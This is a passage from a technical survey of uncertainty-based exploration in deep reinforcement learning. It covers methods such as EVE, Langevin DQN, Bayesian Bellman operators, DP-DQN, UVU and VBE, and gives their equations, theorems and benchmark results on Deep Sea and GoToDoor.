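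$$Z'=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta'}(s',a')+\gamma\eta,\qquad \theta'\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}),\quad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_R^2)$$

The random weights $\theta'$ represent ignorance about the next state's value, and $\eta$ represents chance.

The exact posterior is out of reach for a neural network. EVE relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, according to which the posterior of a well-behaved model approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Its centre is the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ and its covariance is $\mathcal{I}^{-1}/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The Fisher information $\mathcal{I}$ is the average product of the log-likelihood's gradients, so it is large for weights that the data pin down. The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store. The example agent keeps only the diagonal, a running average $f_i$ of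 the squared gradient for each weight. To draw from the posterior, it adds noise to every weight separately:

$$\theta'_i=\hat\theta_i+\frac{z_i}{\sqrt{n\,\omega\,(f_i+\epsilon)}},\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The tuned factor $\omega$ adjusts the effective number of observations, since neighbouring returns share rewards and are not independent. The agent draws $\theta'$ at the start of an episode and acts greedily on it until the end. It also draws a new $\theta'$ at every learning step to calculate the targets. This method requires one extra gradient calculation per learning step, and further draws require almost no computation.

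Neural networks violate several conditions of the theorem. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so there is no single best setting of the weights.

If the Q-values are stored in a table, each weight is one Q-value, and its gradient is zero except when the agent takes that action in that state. The product $nf_i$ then grows roughly in proportion to the visit count $N(s,a)$, and the standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, so it measures one-step novelty. The draws for different actions are also independent. Janz and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling can be as bad as random exploration in this situation. If EVE explores deeply, it must be either because the network's weights affect many states at once or because the sampled targets change the mean $\hat\theta$.

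EVE explores deeply on Deep Sea. On a $30\times30$ grid with 30 seeds, it reached the treasure in more than 70% of its 10,000 episodes, while DQN failed. Schmitt and colleagues also ran all 468 task variants of the Behaviour Suite. On the 62 variants that test exploration, EVE scored about as well as Bootstrapped DQN with 20 members and prior functions, although EVE had a twentieth of the parameters. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the EVE agent had a larger memory of past transitions and trained on ten small batches instead of one large one.

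Replacing Thompson sampling with occasional random moves lowered the exploration score. Calculating the targets from $\hat\theta$ instead of from a random draw lowered it a lot. The score collapsed with standard rectified units (ReLU), which have zero gradient for negative inputs. A weight whose gradient is always zero has $f_i=0$, so only $\epsilon$ limits how much noise it receives. Leaky units avoid this because they keep a small gradient everywhere.

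To check the uncertainty estimates, the researchers ran a random policy for 100 episodes of Deep Sea and compared the posterior's standard deviation with the number of visits to each state. The standard deviation was much larger in unvisited states and tended to fall as visits increased. A plain visit count would also pass this test perfectly, so comparing states visited equally often, some of which lead to unexplored parts of the grid, would have been more informative.

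### Gradient descent with noise

Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, avoid the normal approximation by using training itself to draw samples. Ordinary gradient descent settles at weights that minimise the loss $L$. Langevin Monte Carlo adds random noise to every step, so the weights $w$ keep moving around the minimum:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

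Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. A higher $\beta$ means less noise. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of $w$ approaches one proportional to $\exp(-\beta L(w))$. If $L$ is the sum of squared TD errors plus a penalty on large weights, this distribution is the posterior over $w$ given the targets, assuming normal noise and a normal prior.

The simplest case is a single unknown mean with 100 observations and noise of variance 1. With $L(w)=\sum_i(y_i-w)^2$ and $\beta=1/2$, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a step size of 0.001, each update moves $w$ a fifth of the way to the average of the data and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.063. In the long run, $w$ varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.105, close to the posterior's 0.1. But 80% of any deviation remains after one update, and about 1% after twenty.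 An agent that makes few updates between episodes therefore largely reuses its previous sample.

The version with a regret guarantee works backwards from the last step of the episode, like RLSVI. At each step $h$ it makes $J$ noisy updates, using targets from the Q-function it has just drawn for step $h+1$, so randomness in later values carries over to earlier ones. The theorem assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. After $T$ steps in episodes of length $H$, regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No known randomised algorithm has a better bound in $d$ and $H$, but this bound is still a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$ above the theoretical minimum.

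The proof holds only for failure probabilities of at least about 12%. Ishfaq and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the agent keeps several draws and uses the highest. The noise in the theorem also grows with $H\sqrt d$, which makes the drawn values optimistic often enough for the proof to work. The guarantee therefore depends on deliberately choosing the noise level and does not follow from accurate Bayesian inference alone.

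Adam LMCDQN, the version for deep networks, adds a term from the Adam optimiser, which uses running averages of past gradients, because the losses of deep networks curve very differently in different directions. The theory calls for many updates when the data cover the features unevenly, but in the experiments the number of updates, $J$, was 4 on a chain of states and 1 on Atari games, where more would have made training too slow.

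On chains of 25 to 100 states, with 20 seeds, Adam LMCDQN kept scoring high as the chain grew, while the scores of Bootstrapped DQN and NoisyNet dropped quickly. The Bootstrapped DQN here was the 2016 version, without prior functions. A chain is also an easier test than Deep Sea, because the same action leads right in every state. On eight Atari games, with five seeds and 50 million frames, Adam LMCDQN was competitive with seven other agents, none of which used a novelty bonus, and was clearly ahead on *Gravitar* and *Venture*.

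In *Qbert*, performance depended strongly on the size of the Adam term and only weakly on $\beta$. This fits poorly with the Bayesian explanation, because $\beta$ sets the width of the posterior, while the Adam term is meant to help the optimiser.

*Priors Matter* tests a Bayesian Q-learning algorithm at five temperatures from 0 to 1, where 1 corresponds to the posterior as defined and lower values narrow it. Lower temperatures gave better results. Even on Deep Sea, where too little uncertainty should hurt, an ensemble of most probable solutions did better than the posterior. The paper identifies unsuitable priors and the assumption of normally distributed TD errors as possible causes. If the model is wrong in these ways, more accurate sampling from its posterior won't necessarily improve exploration.

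### A posterior over Bellman operators

What, then, is the posterior about? Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, begin by fixing the Q-function $Q_\omega$ that supplies the targets. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ turns it into a new function:

$$\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega](s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q_\omega(s',a')\big]$$

Each target is a noisy observation of $\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega]$, so fitting the targets gives a posterior over that function. Earlier methods treated it as a posterior over $Q^\pi$. A standard deviation of 0.05 at the corridor's entrance is correct for $\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega]$, because the agent can estimate the entrance's value almost exactly when given a value for the next state.

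The agent still has to find an $\omega$ for which $Q_\omega$ agrees with the posterior mean of $\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega]$. Fellows and colleagues prove that, as the data grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the true $\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega]$, or on the closest function the network can represent. An $\omega$ that meets this condition then gives the same solution as ordinary TD learning, if one exists. The result does not establish how large the uncertainty should be after, say, 50 episodes, and exploration depends on that.

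Their second theorem concerns training. One set of weights, $\psi$, quickly learns to predict the targets, and another, $\omega$, slowly follows it:

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\beta_k(\omega-\psi)$$

If $\omega$ moves slowly enough and the process has stable solutions, both sets of weights converge. This gives a Bayesian reason for the lagging copy of the network that most deep Q-learning agents already use. The second set of weights would be unnecessary if the posterior were actually over $Q^\pi$.

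The practical algorithm, designed for continuous actions, is an ensemble with random priors. Each member has its own $\psi$ and $\omega$, and so its own estimate of later values, which lets uncertainty about the door reach the entrance. Fellows and colleagues tested it on versions of Mountain Car and the cart-pole task with rare rewards and a penalty for every movement. It solved both tasks with all five seeds. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, learned to stand still, and a version tailored to these tasks reached the goal with one seed in five. An otherwise similar Bayesian agent without separate $\omega$ weights failed on both. The researchers take this as evidence for their interpretation, but the failure could have a simpler cause, since lagging targets also stabilise agents that have no posterior.

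*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) shows that an agent can in principle explore optimally under its prior without learning a separate model of the environment. Its Q-function must take the agent's whole history as input, because that history determines what the agent still has to learn.

### Does the belief settle down?

With a limited amount of data, an agent alternates between two steps. It infers a distribution over Q-functions given a distribution over targets, and then it uses the new distribution for the next targets. Nothing guarantees in advance that this process ends, or that the result is independent of the starting point. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, write one round of it as

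$$Q_{\text{new}}=\mathcal{B}_{\mathcal D}(Q)+\varepsilon_{\mathcal D},\qquad Q\sim P$$

where $P$ is the current belief, $\mathcal{B}_{\mathcal D}$ a Bellman operator estimated from the data and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal D}$ noise that represents the local uncertainty. The noise is independent of $Q$.

To see why repeated rounds converge, take two different beliefs, pair up their draws $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and give both the same noise. The noise cancels in the difference:

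$$\big\lVert(\mathcal{B}_{\mathcal D}Q_1+\varepsilon)-(\mathcal{B}_{\mathcal D}Q_2+\varepsilon)\big\rVert_\infty=\lVert\mathcal{B}_{\mathcal D}Q_1-\mathcal{B}_{\mathcal D}Q_2\rVert_\infty\leq\gamma\,\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert_\infty$$

Each round therefore brings the two beliefs closer by at least a factor of $\gamma$, and all starting points lead to the same final belief. This holds for any data set. For a fixed policy and noise with mean zero, the mean of the final belief is the ordinary TD solution, and its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

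$$\Sigma=\gamma^2P_\pi\Sigma P_\pi^\top+\Sigma_\varepsilon$$

where $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next. This is the uncertainty Bellman equation with covariances. In the corridor, with a local standard deviation of 1 at the door and 0.05 at each step, it gives 0.73 at the entrance. It also gives the correct variance of 0.5 for the coin toss between two independent values, where averaging the two variances gives 1.

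The final belief can still be far from the Bayesian posterior when states recur. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever, and its belief about the mean reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value is 100 times the mean reward, so its standard deviation is 10. The equation instead gives $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx0.71$, because it adds fresh noise in every round. This treats the agent's errors about the reward as independent across visits, and independent errors largely cancel. Osband and colleagues avoided this in RLSVI by reusing the same noise for each transition in every round. An ensemble member that always trains on the same resampled data also keeps its errors, so the independence assumption does not describe it exactly.

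Van der Vaart and colleagues count six practical algorithms as approximations of their operator:

| Algorithm | How it represents the belief |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | ensemble |
| EVE | normal distribution over all weights |
| BDQN | posterior over the last layer only |
| Langevin DQN, Adam LMCDQN, SMC-DQN | Monte Carlo samples |

The theorem covers exact updates in a table, so it makes convergence plausible for these algorithms without proving it for their networks.

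In this framework, the target is also too high on average when the same draw of $Q$ supplies both the best next action and its value, because the maximum of noisy values tends to pick out positive errors. In a small tabular problem with unbiased data, this overestimation grew in proportion to the noise. Choosing the action with one draw and evaluating it with another, independent draw removed the overestimation. Some of this bias may be useful for exploration, though, because it raises the mean value of states that lead to uncertain ones. This could be part of the reason EVE needs its sampled targets.

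The researchers also used value uncertainty in PPO to allow larger policy changes where the agent is confident of an action's advantage. Across 16 environments and 20 seeds, an ensemble version did considerably better than ordinary PPO in several environments and never much worse. A version with an EVE-style posterior also did better in several, but did significantly worse on a simplified *Breakout*.

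### A prior on the data instead of the weights

It is hard to say what a prior on a million weights implies about values in places the agent has never been. A newer method puts the prior on the data instead. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, treats the distribution that produces the agent's transitions as unknown and gives it a Dirichlet process prior. This prior has two ingredients, a distribution $F_0$ of imaginary transitions and a strength $\alpha$, which acts like a number of imaginary observations. After $n$ real transitions with empirical distribution $\mathbb{P}_n$, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, centred on

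$$\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\,\mathbb{P}_n+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,F_0$$

A draw from it is a set of random weights on the recorded transitions and on some imaginary ones. Training a Q-network on this weighted mixture gives one random Q-function. When $\alpha=0$, the mixture contains only the recorded transitions, much as in Bootstrapped DQN without prior functions.

The algorithm, DP-DQN, keeps one network. Before each episode on a $20\times20$ Deep Sea grid, it draws 50 imaginary transitions, each with a state and next state chosen at random from all grid cells and a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then takes ten gradient steps on a mixture of these and recorded transitions, and freezes the network until the episode ends.

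DP-DQN departs from the exact posterior by replacing $n$, the number of recorded transitions, with a counter that grows with the size of the TD errors. Vashishtha makes this change because with $\alpha=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the imaginary transitions would have a total weight of only 0.03%, and exploration would stop before the agent found the treasure. With the counter, thousands of unsurprising failures barely reduce that weight.

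Over ten seeds, DP-DQN took 602 episodes on average to learn to reach the treasure reliably, compared with 5,210 for Bootstrapped DQN with 20 members and prior functions. DP-DQN used about 5 seconds of processor time, and Bootstrapped DQN used 103. On larger grids, with a bigger network and six seeds per size, the number of episodes DP-DQN needed grew roughly as $N^{1.45}$, reaching 1,925 at $N=50$.

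Most of this success depends on the imaginary rewards. Real rewards on the grid are zero or slightly negative everywhere except at the treasure, while the imaginary ones average 0.5 in every cell. The results at $N=20$ change completely with the choice of prior:

| Imaginary rewards | Mean | Result on the $20\times20$ grid |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | solved in 602 episodes |
| Highest of ten standard normal draws | 1.54 | solved in 612 episodes |
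| Standard normal | 0 | never solved |
| None ($\alpha=0$) | – | never solved |

The standard normal prior is more spread out than the uniform one, so the deciding factor is optimism about unfamiliar cells rather than uncertainty itself. None of the comparison agents on Deep Sea started out equally optimistic or had a novelty bonus, so the experiment can't show that DP-DQN does better than agents with either feature.

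The prior also needs a way to generate plausible states. That is easy when the states are grid cells from a known list, but much harder for camera images, and DP-DQN was not tested on Atari games. It found the reward in its first episode on a ten-state chain, but the prior nearly contained the solution, because the imaginary transitions moved as the real ones do and gave rewards of about 1 for going right and about 0 for going left. In tasks with less helpful priors, the advantage disappeared. DP-DQN needed 27 episodes to solve a six-state River Swim, against 7 for PSRL, and 17 to solve Mountain Car, against 15 for Bootstrapped DQN. It has no regret bound yet.

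A single network is enough for Thompson sampling because the agent needs only one draw per episode. Measuring the uncertainty takes several draws, and with this method each draw requires training. To compare uncertainty inside and outside the data in a regression test, Vashishtha trained ten networks, which took about as long as training an ensemble of ten with prior functions. An agent that needs a standard deviation to be pessimistic or decline a task would therefore save little training time over an ensemble.

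## Universal Value-Function Uncertainties: errors in predicting a random value function

DP-DQN, like an ensemble, has to train several networks to measure its uncertainty. Universal Value-Function Uncertainties (UVU) needs only one trained network besides the Q-network. Zanger and colleagues based UVU on RND, which trains a network to match a fixed random one and uses the remaining error as a sign of unfamiliarity. UVU trains its network by TD, so the error at a state also depends on what the policy will do later.

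### A reward with a known value function

Let $g(s,a)$ be a network with random weights that never change. UVU treats $g$ as the Q-function of the policy $\pi$ under study and works backwards to the rewards that would make this true:

$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

A second network, $u$, learns by TD from the recorded transitions, with these synthetic rewards in place of the real ones. The uncertainty at any state and action is the squared error $(u(s,a)-g(s,a))^2$.

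Adding up the synthetic rewards along a path shows that $g$ is the exact value function for them:

$$\big[g_0-\gamma g_1\big]+\gamma\big[g_1-\gamma g_2\big]+\gamma^2\big[g_2-\gamma g_3\big]+\cdots=g_0$$

Here $g_t$ is the output of $g$ at step $t$, and everything after the first term cancels. Wahab and colleagues point out two problems with the seemingly simpler approach of drawing a random reward function and letting $u$ learn its values. Nobody would know the correct values, so there would be no way to measure the error, and the network might not be able to represent those values.

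If $u$ has fitted a recorded transition, then $u(s,a)=r_g+\gamma u(s',a')$. Subtracting $g(s,a)$ from both sides gives

$$u(s,a)-g(s,a)=\gamma\,\big[u(s',a')-g(s',a')\big]$$

The error at one step is therefore the discounted error at the next. If the data follow the policy to the end of an episode, where no future value remains, the error is zero at every earlier step too. If the policy takes an action that is not in the data, $u$ has not been trained to match $g$ there, and the resulting error spreads to earlier states.

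Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states and a discount of 0.7. The data come from an agent that always took action $a$. The policy under study also takes $a$ in the first two states but takes the untried action $b$ in the third. If $u$ and $g$ differ by 1 for that action, the error is 0.7 one step earlier and 0.49 two steps earlier. For a policy that keeps taking $a$, the error in the first state is zero. The RND error for taking $a$ in the first state would be close to zero for both policies.

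Both networks also receive an input $z$ that identifies the task or policy, which is why the method is called universal. One trained $u$ can therefore give uncertainties for a family of policies. On a longer chain, a single UVU network with 128 outputs gave uncertainties similar to those of an ensemble of 128 Q-functions. Uncertainty was high early in the chain for policies likely to take $b$ at some point, and low near the end or for policies that rarely took it.

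The errors have signs, which helps when the environment is random. In the earlier coin-toss example, where averaging the variances gave 1 instead of 0.5, $u$ learns the average of the two outcomes. Its error is then the average of two independent errors, which has the correct variance of 0.5.

But once $u$ is fully trained, its error does not reflect how often the agent has tried an action. If a door stayed shut on the only try, the method gives no uncertainty about it as long as the data cover everything that followed, and the same is true of Successor Uncertainties. In practice $u$ needs many updates to fit a transition, so rarely tried actions may keep some error for a while, but that error depends on how long $u$ trains and not on a belief about the door.

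### Why the error equals an ensemble's variance

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks, UVU's error has the same size as the disagreement in an ensemble of Q-functions. The proof uses two measures of similarity between inputs $x=(s,a,z)$. The first, $\kappa(x,x')$, is the covariance of a network's outputs at $x$ and $x'$ over random starting weights. The second, $\Theta(x,x')$, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's gradients at the two inputs. It measures how much a training step at one input changes the output at the other. As the network's width approaches infinity, the NTK stops depending on the random weights and stays constant during training.

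Training then acts on the network's outputs as a linear operation, and its result has an exact formula. Let $X$ be the recorded inputs, $X'$ the inputs that follow them, and $r$ the vector of rewards. A network that starts as $f_0$ and trains by TD until it converges ends as

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}\big(f_0(X)-\gamma f_0(X')-r\big),\qquad \Delta=\Theta_{XX}-\gamma\,\Theta_{X'X}$$

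The bracket contains the TD errors before training, and the factors in front of it translate them into a correction at $x$. Since $f_0$ is random with mean zero, the trained outputs follow a normal distribution with mean $\Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}r$. Their variance, which is the variance of an infinitely large ensemble, is

$$\sigma_Q^2(x)=\kappa_{xx}-2\,\Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}\Lambda_x+\Theta_{xX}\Delta^{-1}\big(\Lambda_X-\gamma\Lambda_{X'}\big)\Delta^{-\top}\Theta_{Xx}$$

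where $\Lambda_{y}=\kappa_{Xy}-\gamma\,\kappa_{X'y}$ for any set of inputs $y$. The rewards do not appear in the variance. In this limit, an ensemble that trains on the same data throughout disagrees only because of its random starting weights, and the amount of disagreement depends on which transitions the data contain, not on what they paid.

The link to UVU takes one more step. Putting the synthetic reward into the formula for $f_\infty$ and subtracting $g$ shows that the error $u-g$ develops like a Q-function that trains on zero reward and starts at $u_0-g$. This starting point is the difference of two independent random networks, so it has twice the variance of one. Training applies the same linear operation to it as to each ensemble member. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the ensemble's variance:

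$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(u(x)-g(x)\big)^2\Big]=\sigma_Q^2(x)$$

With $\gamma=0$, the synthetic reward is $g(s,a)$ and UVU becomes RND. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers this one-step case. RND errors correspond to disagreement among networks trained by ordinary regression, while UVU errors correspond to disagreement among networks trained by TD.

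A single squared error is a very noisy estimate of a variance, so practical versions give $u$ and $g$ many outputs, or heads, and average the squared errors. A second corollary states that the average over $M$ heads has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of $M+1$ separate Q-functions. The ensemble needs one more member because it has to estimate its own mean, while UVU's errors have a known mean of zero. Both estimates follow a scaled chi-squared distribution with $M$ degrees of freedom:

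$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2\;\sim\;\frac{\sigma_Q^2(x)}{M}\,\chi^2(M)$$

The standard deviation of such an estimate, relative to the true variance, is $\sqrt{2/M}$. This is 100% for an ensemble of 3, 38% for 15, and 24% for 35. With 512 heads, UVU would reduce it to about 6%. Much of the method's appeal is that each extra head adds little computation, because all heads share the hidden layers. Despite this sharing, the heads are independent in the infinite-width limit, but they are only approximately independent in a real network.

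### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers fully connected networks of infinite width, trained with infinitely small gradient steps on the whole data set until they converge. It assumes fixed data and a fixed policy, which excludes exploration, where new data keep arriving and the policy changes in response. It also excludes the lagging copy of the network that most Q-learning agents use to compute their targets. The NTK stays constant, so the network never learns new features, which is a large part of what deep networks do with images.

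The matrix $\Delta$ must also be positive definite. With a single transition, $\Delta=\Theta(x,x)-\gamma\,\Theta(x',x)$. Suppose each training step at $x$ changes the output at $x'$ twice as much as the output at $x$. With $\gamma=0.7$, raising the output at $x$ by 1 to close a gap of 1 also raises the target by 1.4, so the gap widens with every update and training diverges. Zanger and colleagues note that this instability comes from TD learning, not from the assumption of infinite width. In their experiments, they reduce the risk by scaling hidden vectors to unit length.

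Even where the theorem holds, it compares UVU with an ensemble and not with the correct Bayesian answer, and the ensemble's variance can differ greatly from that answer. One example has a single recorded transition from $x$ to $x'$, with $\gamma=0.7$, an untried policy action at $x'$, and both kernels equal to 1 between an input and itself. If the kernels are 0 between $x$ and $x'$, as in a table, the variance is 1 at $x'$ and 0.49 at $x$, as in the chain. If they are 0.5 instead, because the network generalises between the two inputs, the formula gives 1.78 at $x'$ and 0.87 at $x$. Applying Bayes' rule to the observed reward, with the same prior over the two values, gives 0.95 and 0.47. Generalisation increases the ensemble's variance here, and therefore UVU's, because each update at $x$ also moves the value at $x'$, and with it the target.

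In his dissertation, Zanger closes the gap for RND by replacing the random target with one built from the network's gradients, chosen so that the covariance of the initial error equals the NTK. The errors then behave like draws from a Bayesian posterior for a wide network. *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* (Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of TD learning to regularised training and derives an upper confidence bound on the value function that a network can estimate directly.

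### Declining tasks in GoToDoor

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU in GoToDoor, a grid world with four doors of different colours. The task $z$ specifies one of six colours. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random place. Each episode lasts 50 steps.

The data come from an agent that behaved competently if the door it was looking for was on the south or west wall. If the door was on the north or east wall, the agent followed a fixed random Q-network. The data therefore include most combinations of task and grid, but many of them only with poor behaviour. To do better, an agent has to depart from the recorded behaviour, and its value estimates for doing so may be wrong.

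At the start of each test episode, the agent sees the grid, rejects four of the six colours and then has to attempt one of the other two. The grid has four doors, so two colours are missing from it. If each wall has one door, two more colours are on the badly covered walls, and a perfect agent would reject exactly those four. The agents rank the tasks by the uncertainty of the action they would take first, so a method can succeed even if the size of its uncertainty is wrong.

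The UVU agent had 512 heads. During training, each head picked its own next actions by adding its error to the Q-network's estimates, much as each ensemble member follows its own Q-function. The table gives average returns for three maximum grid sizes.

| Agent | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| RND with prior mechanism | 10.41 | 7.40 | 5.64 |
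| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 3 members | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 15 members | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 35 members | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 on small grids and scored slightly higher on large ones, although the 90% confidence intervals overlap at size 10. It also used far less computation. Changing the width of the networks affected UVU about as much as it affected the ensemble and plain DQN, so finite width did not seem to hurt UVU more than the others. The scores are for the best policy found during 100,000 training steps, so they somewhat overstate how well every agent would perform in use.

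Plain RND did worse than rejecting tasks at random at every grid size, so its signal was misleading rather than just weak. The version with the prior mechanism starts from the same RND errors but does very well.

The improved version learns a second Q-function, $B$, from the RND errors, as many novelty agents do. The prior mechanism then adds the local error to the output wherever $B$ appears, including in its own targets:

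$$\hat B(s,a,z)=B(s,a,z)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon_{\text{RND}}(s,a,z)^2$$

In the chain, no recorded transition begins with action $b$ in the third state. The RND error for $b$ may be large, but it never enters the training data as a reward, and an ordinary $B$ could output zero for $b$. Suppose half the squared RND error is 1 for $b$ and zero for everything in the data. Without the mechanism, $B$ learns a value of zero for the earlier states. With it, the target is $0.7\times(0+1)=0.7$ one step earlier and 0.49 two steps earlier.

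At size 5, this addition gave RND 97% of UVU's improvement over random rejection, and at size 10 about two thirds. RND with this addition also beat the ensemble of three at every size. One-step novelty can therefore provide most of the benefit of value uncertainty in this test, if the agent passes novelty back in time and evaluates it for actions missing from the data. UVU does both without a separate mechanism. UVU's remaining lead on larger grids may come from handling errors as signed quantities, since the RND version treats squared errors as rewards and discounts them by $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^2$. The experiment does not separate this from other differences, such as the number of networks that have to learn well at the same time.

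GoToDoor alone is a narrow basis for judging a general method. UVU appeared at ICLR 2026, and the chapter on it in Zanger's May 2026 dissertation has the same table of results and no other decision task. Neither the preprint nor the dissertation tests using UVU to guide exploration.

### The same error as a reason to explore

Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE) uses the same synthetic reward for exploration and is probably the older method. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White presented the VBE paper at a conference in August 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026, but Wahab's master's thesis of the same title dates from 2023. Zanger and colleagues first posted UVU in May 2025. UVU added the theorem about ensembles and the use with many tasks or policies.

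VBE draws $k$ random value functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$ and trains a predictor $\hat f_i$ for each by TD on its synthetic reward. The agent adds the largest error to its ordinary value estimate when it chooses an action:

$$a=\arg\max_a\big[q(s,a)+c\,b(s,a)\big],\qquad b(s,a)=\max_i\big|\hat f_i(s,a)-f_i(s,a)\big|$$

The bonus affects only the choice of action. The value function $q$ learns from the real reward alone, so Wahab and colleagues can add VBE to an existing algorithm, in their case Double DQN. They train one randomly chosen predictor per step, so VBE only roughly doubles the computation, however large $k$ is. Training one predictor at a time also makes the bonus decay more slowly, since each predictor gets only a fraction of the updates.

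Prior functions in Bootstrapped DQN work through the same kind of random reward, but as part of the value function that the agent follows. VBE keeps the random reward separate from the agent's value function, so raising $c$ makes the agent explore more without making $q$ harder to learn.

### Optimism before a first visit

Suppose an agent has gone left a hundred times in some state and never right. An ordinary novelty bonus can lead the agent back to states where the bonus was high, but it cannot reliably encourage the agent to go right, because no recorded transition contains that action.

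In VBE, $f_i$ and $\hat f_i$ start as two independent random functions, and only training brings them together. Their outputs for going left now match, but their outputs for going right still differ by roughly as much as they did at the start, unless the network has generalised from other data. The bonus for going right is therefore large before the agent has tried it.

Two random functions may give similar outputs by chance, so the method takes the maximum difference over several pairs. If the initial outputs are standard normal, a single pair differs by less than 0.1 about 6% of the time. For two independent pairs, the chance that both do is 0.3%, and for twenty it is negligible.

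Wahab and colleagues prove a bound on how large $c$ must be for the initial estimate of an action to exceed any chosen value $q_{\max}$ with probability $1-\delta$. They assume that each network's last layer has $n$ features of total length 1 and random weights of variance $1/n$. The condition that follows from their proof is

$$c\;\geq\;\sqrt{\frac n\pi}\;\frac{q_{\max}-z/\sqrt n}{\sqrt{\log(k/2)-\log\log(2/\delta)}}$$

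where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\delta/2$. The published statement leaves out the square root in the denominator. With 50 features, 20 functions, $q_{\max}=1$ and a probability of 90%, $c$ has to be about 4.5. The guarantee applies to one state and action at a time, not to all of them together.

In their Deep Sea experiments, $c$ was 1. That can still be enough, because exploration usually doesn't require optimism above the highest possible return. An untried action only has to look better than the familiar ones, whose values on that grid are close to zero.

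Nothing guarantees that the bonuses eventually shrink to zero. Each $\hat f_i$ can in principle represent $f_i$ exactly, and existing theory shows convergence for some networks under a fixed policy, but in VBE both the agent's behaviour and the policy it evaluates keep changing. The bonuses did shrink to zero in all of the researchers' runs.

### Deep Sea with and without its reward

The test on Deep Sea without any reward, where VBE visited every reachable cell, also included two agents with ordinary novelty bonuses. One used RND, and the other used ACB, which derives its bonus from an ensemble of networks trained to predict random noise. On the 50-row grid, which has 1,275 reachable cells, all agents found about the first 300 at a similar rate. ACB then largely stopped finding new cells, and RND found them only very slowly.

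Another variant, VBE-SL, trained its predictors to copy the random functions directly, without TD. Its bonus measures one-step novelty but, like VBE's, applies to untried actions. VBE-SL visited more cells than RND or ACB and fewer than VBE. Since VBE-SL and VBE differ only in how their predictors learn, this is one of the cleaner comparisons between novelty and value uncertainty. Optimism about untried actions provides part of VBE's advantage over RND and ACB, and learning by TD adds to it.

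It is less clear why TD adds more. Wahab and colleagues suggest that the error of a directly trained predictor shrinks too fast, while VBE's predictors learn at about the same pace as the main value function. They also want the agent to account for uncertainty in later states. But the synthetic reward needs a next action $a'$, and VBE chooses the one with the highest $q$, ignoring the bonus. Once the predictors have converged, the error therefore reflects only uncertainty in the states this greedy policy would reach. If the policy turns back in the corridor before it reaches the unopened door, the error at the entrance does not reflect the uncertainty behind the door. The slow decay of the errors may therefore matter as much as what they measure after convergence.

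The choice of next action also changes how VBE compares with novelty bonuses. With the reward restored in Deep Sea, RND failed to learn the best policy in most runs, and ACB failed too. When the researchers chose next actions by the value plus the bonus and replaced the deeper network with a single linear layer, both methods learned quickly and outperformed VBE.

They traced this to an unintended effect of training on the linear layer's bias term, a single number added to every output. Under the optimistic rule, the optimiser's momentum kept pushing this number up, which raised the bonus values everywhere, even for actions the agent had never tried. On a table of states without a bias term, RND and ACB again failed to cover the grid. Their failure on Deep Sea therefore reflects their design, which does nothing to make them optimistic about untried actions. But a small implementation detail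 can supply that optimism, and a benchmark score alone would not show where it came from.

VBE itself usually did better with the greedy rule. Under the optimistic rule, agents with several random functions explored too much to learn the best policy in the time available.

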